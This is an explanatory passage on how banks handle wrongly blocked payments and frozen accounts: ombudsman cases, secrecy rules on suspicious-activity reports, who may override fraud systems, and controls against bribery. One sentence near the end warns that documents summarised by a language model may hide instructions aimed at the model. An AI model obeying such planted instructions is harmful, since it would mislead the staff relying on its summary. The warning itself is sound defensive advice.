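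In Britain, the paying and receiving banks normally split the cost of refunding a scam victim equally. This gives the receiving bank a direct reason to freeze suspicious accounts, some of which belong to honest people. US law puts pressure on banks mainly to stop transfers made by strangers, because consumers can usually recover unauthorised transfers but often can't recover money they were tricked into sending themselves.

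Making banks liable for missed fraud is still reasonable, since they can prevent it more easily than most customers can. The imbalance arises because wrongly refusing a payment costs a bank so little. If the bank in the example had to pay €45 in compensation for each wrongful refusal, on top of its own €5 cost, refusing a payment would be cheaper than allowing it only when the risk of fraud exceeded 4.8%, almost ten times the previous threshold. The effect would be that large only if the bank also compensated customers who never complain, so it would need a way to find its own mistakes, such as a random holdout for card payments or an expert audit of blocked transfers.

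## Appeals, unblocking and staff override

A customer whose card payment is blocked by mistake can often fix this in minutes by confirming the payment on their phone and trying again, but recovering a frozen account can take months. The bank mainly needs to know who is paying to release a card payment, while to lift a freeze it may also need to know where the money came from, and it may have to get that information from another bank or the police. Switching to another card doesn't help much, because the customer's money is in the frozen account.

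### From the first notice to the courts

The first notice of a block may contain very little information. A man complained to Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, that Santander had blocked his online account and told him only to call a number. He couldn't pay his local bills. The investigator thought the bank had asked reasonable questions and finished its checks promptly (*DRN-5750606*).

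Customers then have to prove their identity, which can be difficult even when the bank doesn't suspect fraud. In August 2024, a NatWest customer asked the bank to close his account and transfer the balance, but he couldn't pass its verification. According to CIFO, the financial ombudsman for the Channel Islands, he spent more than three months moving his money out through online banking, sending the daily maximum. He could not have done this if his account had been frozen.

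The first member of staff a customer reaches may be able to see a block but not lift it. In August 2024, Santander's automated system stopped a transfer by Ms W, who was sending money to someone who would invest it for her. She found the bank's questions intrusive and didn't answer them all. The bank then blocked her online access and allowed no transfers without its fraud team's approval. Her debit card still worked, but it was of limited use to her abroad. She asked the bank to cancel the payment, but it kept the restrictions. After about six weeks it finished its checks, warned her that the money was at high risk, and let her send it, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5746005*.

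A specialist team can be much quicker when the customer has the right evidence. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5911994* describes how NatWest restricted Mr S's account on 13 February 2025, after another bank reported a problem with money it had sent there. He showed NatWest the next day that the transaction was genuine, and the bank lifted the restrictions within hours. But NatWest restricted the account again on 18 March because another bank had reported a different transaction, made in December.

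A case can also stall because nobody follows it up. When Santander asked the police to look into a payment by Miss F, an officer visited her in mid-April 2024 and had no concerns. Santander said it never received his report. It chased the officer only when Miss F got in touch in late August, and then unblocked the account. By then she had made the payment another way, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5637429*. If the bank had set a date to check on the case, it could have found the missing report in the spring.

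A customer whose problem is still unresolved can make a formal complaint to the bank and then go to an ombudsman. Ireland's financial ombudsman received 7,004 complaints in 2025, and almost 1,300 failed because the customer hadn't completed the firm's own complaints process, according to The Irish Times' *Record number of complaints made to Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman* (2026). Complaints took 8.3 months on average to close. In Britain, an investigator gives a view first, and a customer who disagrees can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. Ms W had until September 2025 to accept or reject the final decision in her case, almost a year after she got her account back. An ombudsman can compensate a customer who couldn't pay the rent, but will rarely act in time to prevent the missed payment.

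Going to court may not be quicker. Kyle Horn, who owns a precious-metals business in San Diego, alleges that Bank of America suddenly closed his account with about $50,000 locked inside, almost ruining the business. Eighteen months later he was still trying to get the money, according to *Frozen or stolen?* (Place, 2026). He is suing to recover it and to win protections for other customers. This is only his side of the dispute. If the bank has reported him to the authorities as suspicious, it isn't allowed to tell him.

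Courts don't always make a bank explain why it closed an account. A US federal judge dismissed a suit by an anonymous man whose account Bank of America had closed after 34 years, leaving him without an explanation, according to Courthouse News' *Mystery Man Can't Sue Bank of America for Closing His Account*. Customers with the same complaint can share the cost of suing. A court has allowed Californians whose benefit accounts the bank froze during the pandemic to sue as a group, according to *Federal Court Certifies Five California Classes in Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Case*, an announcement by their lawyers, Cotchett, Pitre & McCarthy.

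### What ombudsmen decide

Ombudsmen mostly consider whether the bank behaved reasonably, not whether the payment was fraudulent. Ms W's ombudsman accepted that banks sometimes block legitimate payments and that this doesn't make the block unfair. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4216442*, which also concerned a Santander customer, the ombudsman expected the bank to act "in precisely the way they did". When customers receive compensation, it tends to be for what happens after the block.

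Three other cases follow the same pattern. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4803241* concerns a couple whose Co-operative Bank account had received the proceeds of fraud. In the Channel Islands, CIFO dealt with a customer whose accounts HSBC blocked in March 2023 and closed in June 2024. Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman* reports the third case, from New Zealand's banking ombudsman.

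| What the bank did | Paid or offered | Reason for the compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Santander restricted Ms W's account for about six weeks | £400 | Delays and poor communication |
| The Co-operative Bank froze an account for twelve days too long | £250 | Slow investigation |
| HSBC blocked accounts for just over 15 months | £2,000, including £1,000 for lost interest | Length of the block and poor service |
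| A New Zealand bank stopped a NZ$500,000 transfer to buy gold | NZ$1,500 | How it explained the delay |

The sums don't necessarily cover what the customer lost. The gold buyer said the exchange rate had moved against him during the delay, but the ombudsman did not uphold that part of his complaint. Ms W argued that her investment would have grown, but her ombudsman refused to award the gain because nobody could tell when the third party would have invested the money. The ombudsman thought the £50 Santander had included for lost interest was reasonable.

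These decisions show how ombudsmen reason, but not how often customers win. South Africa's ombudsman for banks and insurers, the National Financial Ombud Scheme, finalised 8,325 cases in 2025, according to its *NFO Banking Division Exposes Rising Threat Of "Mule Accounts"* (2026). About 8% (roughly 670) concerned accounts that banks had closed or restricted over suspected fraud. Of these, 73% (about 490) were about freezes. Another 16% were about entries on a fraud register, which can last ten years and make it hard to get a job.

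The scheme adds that 77% of complaints ended in the bank's favour and 23% in the customer's, but doesn't specify which complaints. It then says banks gave adequate reasons for ending customer relationships, so the 23% may cover only closures and restrictions. Customers won 17% of all banking complaints in 2025, down from 21% in 2024, according to Moonstone's *Banking complaints surge as fraudsters follow customers online*, so the 23% isn't the rate for banking as a whole. It could also combine banking with consumer credit, where customers won 62% of complaints. Adding about 1,300 credit cases would raise the banking rate from 17% to 23%. The 23% is therefore not a reliable success rate for complaints about frozen accounts.

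These percentages aren't false positive rates, because a bank can win a complaint after freezing an honest customer's account if it had good reason at the time, and most wrongly blocked customers probably never reach an ombudsman. It is more telling that, as Moonstone reports, banks in some cases considered the customer's evidence only after the ombudsman became involved. They could have looked at it weeks earlier without weakening their fraud checks.

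Ombudsmen also penalise banks for acting too late. Banking customers in South Africa recovered R53 million through formal complaints in 2025, about 60% of it in fraud cases. In most cases where customers won money, the bank had failed to act quickly enough once it knew of the fraud, according to the National Financial Ombud Scheme's *NFO Strengthens Trust With Sweeping Consumer Wins* (2026). A freeze may be the only way for a victim to recover stolen money. In one South African case, a woman had opened several accounts to receive and pass on money for a supposed cryptocurrency trader. She may have believed the trader was genuine, but releasing the money could have cost other people their savings.

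### Why staff may refuse to explain

Banks must report suspected crime to the authorities, and the law forbids them to tell the customer about the report, because a criminal who knew of it could move the money or destroy evidence. In Britain, revealing the report can be an offence called tipping off. The National Crime Agency, which receives the reports, can give a bank a defence against money-laundering charges but not against tipping off (Rappo, Kay and Shafton, 2024).

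British law can also stop a bank from moving the money. A bank that handles money it suspects is criminal may commit an offence unless it first reports its suspicion and gets consent from the National Crime Agency, according to the government's *Guidance on money laundering reporting obligations*. The agency has seven working days to answer. If it refuses, a 31-day standstill begins, which the authorities can apply to extend, under *Circular 008/2018* (2018). If it doesn't answer, the law treats its silence as consent, as a court explained in *NCA Judgment* (2017).

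Without an extension, this takes at most about six weeks. Neither the bank nor the customer can hurry it, and the bank can't tell the customer that it is happening. But a bank that has kept an account frozen for six months needs a further reason, such as an extension or a court order. (The Channel Islands have their own laws, so this timetable doesn't apply to the HSBC case there.)

A bank that suspects some of the money in an account doesn't always have to freeze all of it. British banks can process ordinary account payments below a certain amount without asking the agency, and the government's guidance gives mortgage payments as an example. The limit rose from £1,000 to £3,000 in July 2025, according to the accountancy body ICAEW's *Defence against money laundering*. A bank may therefore be able to let a customer pay £900 in rent from a suspect account. *Exemptions for handling mixed suspected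 criminal and legitimate property*, a government impact assessment, says that freezing legitimate money along with suspect money can harm innocent people. It proposed letting banks release the value of the legitimate part, but warned that setting the rest aside might alert a suspect who could still see the account.

US secrecy rules on suspicious activity reports are narrower than many banks seem to have assumed. In September 2026, the Treasury's financial crime bureau (FinCEN) and four banking regulators clarified them in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. A bank must not reveal that a report exists, but it can normally discuss the facts behind it, including the dates, amounts and parties. It can tell a customer that a restriction may be related to suspected fraud, or ask what a payment was for, even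 if the customer could guess from the conversation that the bank has filed a report.

The clarification allows banks to explain more but doesn't require them to. An employee who lets slip that a report exists may lose their job, and the bank may face penalties and lawsuits, according to The National Law Review's *New Guidance Addresses SAR Confidentiality and Customer Communications*. Refusing to explain can lead to disputes and complaints, but the employee on the phone usually fears those less. Most staff will keep quiet unless the bank gives them wording that its lawyers have approved.

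### What a bank can still tell the customer

Banks also keep quiet to avoid teaching fraudsters how the system works. That can justify withholding a threshold or a rule's exact conditions, but not hiding the block itself, because a fraudster whose transfer has failed already knows about it. The bank has to ask for evidence, such as an invoice, before it can clear anyone. Asking reveals that invoices matter, and a criminal may forge one, but the bank can check it with the company named on it.

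In a useful notice to a small builder, the bank might explain that it has stopped transfers out of the account because of concerns about a £4,000 payment received on 3 June, and that the debit card still works. It would ask for the invoice and the customer's name, give a direct phone number for the team handling the case, and promise a review by 10 June whether or not the builder replies. None of this reveals a score or whether a report exists. If identifying the payment might harm an investigation, the bank would have to leave out the payment's details, but it could still give the review date and phone number.

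A bank should use the same wording in its notice for every suspected fraud, whether or not it has filed a report. If it explained ordinary blocks fully and went silent only after reporting someone, customers would soon learn that silence meant a report. A standard notice also protects this secret better than leaving each member of staff to decide what to hold back.

Someone should also be responsible for meeting each review date. On that date, they should have to lift the restriction or record a current reason for keeping it. Even a police decision may not end a block. HSBC blocked a woman's accounts in June 2023 to protect her assets, and the police decided in January 2024 to take no further action. According to CIFO, her son then registered a power of attorney, on the bank's advice, to help unblock the accounts.

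### Releasing a payment or switching off a rule

Firms publish little about who may overrule their fraud systems. Santander required its fraud team to approve Ms W's transfers, which makes sense for a suspected scam, where a confident customer can easily persuade someone without training. The same requirement would be excessive for a £30 card payment that the cardholder has just confirmed. A firm could divide the authority like this:

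| Override | Who authorises it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Release a refused card payment | Customer-service staff, after an identity check | That payment only |
| Release a suspected scam payment | A fraud analyst who has spoken to the customer | The agreed payee and amount |
| Lift a freeze | A fraud analyst and a second approver | A new freeze needs new evidence |
| Allow-list a customer or payee | A fraud manager | A maximum amount and an expiry date |
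| Switch off a faulty rule | The specialist on duty, at any hour | A second specialist checks the decision the next day |

Allow-listing makes the system approve payments it would otherwise stop. It is convenient for a customer who pays the same overseas supplier every month, but it also helps anyone who takes over that customer's account. The exemption should therefore cover only one supplier and a normal range of amounts.

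Suppose a data error on a Friday evening puts a letting agent's account on a bank's block list. By Monday morning the bank has refused 600 rent payments, and 12 tenants have called. If staff release those 12 payments one by one, the other 588 tenants still haven't paid their rent, and the bank will refuse the next payment too. An alert should therefore go to the specialist on duty when several staff override the same rule for the same reason within an hour.

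The specialist then has to find the smallest change that fixes the problem. Switching off the whole block list would free the letting agent but also let through payments to known criminals, so removing the one entry is better. If a new version of a rule is at fault, the specialist can restore the old version or set the new one to record matches without blocking payments. Both options depend on the log, which should show the versions of the rules, lists, model and threshold used for every decision. For every override, it should also show who made it, the evidence for it, what it covered and how the payment turned out.

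### Correcting errors that nobody reported

Removing the letting agent from the list doesn't release the rent payments already stopped, so the bank also has to search its log for every payment the faulty entry blocked, score those payments again without it, and contact every customer whose payment would have been approved. It shouldn't resend the money automatically, because some tenants will have paid another way, as Miss F did. For a long time, Bank of America corrected its reversed claims only for customers who asked, while Michigan eventually reviewed the fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Michigan's approach is the right one, though the review would have helped much more two years earlier.

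The mistake may also have affected other parts of the system. If the fraud score uses recent refusals, all 600 tenants will look riskier until the bank deletes the mistaken refusals from their records. Some tenants may have had their accounts frozen after repeated attempts to pay, and the bank may have warned other banks about the letting agent. The log has to link these later actions to the original error so that staff can undo them too.

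Overturned blocks can improve the model, but they are a biased sample of its mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly blocks 800 payments from established customers and 200 from new ones. If 10% of the established customers and 2% of the new ones appeal, and all of them win, the bank overturns 80 blocks in the first group and 4 in the second. New customers suffered 20% of the errors but account for less than 5% of the corrections, so a model retrained on these corrections would learn almost nothing about them. The bank needs randomised audits to find the wrongful blocks that customers don't appeal.

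The bank should treat an analyst's decision to release a payment as a provisional label until the usual time for fraud reports has passed, because the decision doesn't prove the payment was legitimate. It also shouldn't label a blocked payment as fraud just because nobody appealed.

### When criminals use the override

Criminals have good reason to deceive or bribe anyone who can release a payment. A thief who has taken over an account may change the phone number and then call to complain about the block. Staff should therefore call back on a number the bank held before any recent changes. A call won't always expose a scam, so the analyst needs evidence about the payee as well as the payer.

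Documents can be false too. One South African customer supported a car-finance application with forged payslips. The ombudsman found that the "salary" in his bank statements was money he had transferred between his own accounts. Staff who lift blocks also need to check documents against records from another source. If a language model has summarised the documents, staff should still open the originals in case they contain hidden instructions to the model.

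To make bribery harder, the system can assign cases at random and stop staff from opening other cases without recording a reason. Staff should not handle cases involving their relatives or be able to edit the log. Releasing a large payment or lifting a freeze can require a second approver, whom the system also picks at random. Keeping a freeze beyond its review date should also require a second approval, so that staff aren't pushed towards blocking.

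The firm can also compare how often each analyst's released payments turn out to be fraudulent. If the normal rate is 2% and an analyst releases 400 payments in a month, about eight should be fraudulent. Chance is very unlikely to explain 20, though the analyst may have had harder cases or believed a convincing story. The comparison is also slow because fraud labels arrive late, and it would miss an analyst who took a bribe to release two very large payments. To catch that kind of bribery, the firm has to examine the largest releases individually, including how each case reached the analyst who approved it.
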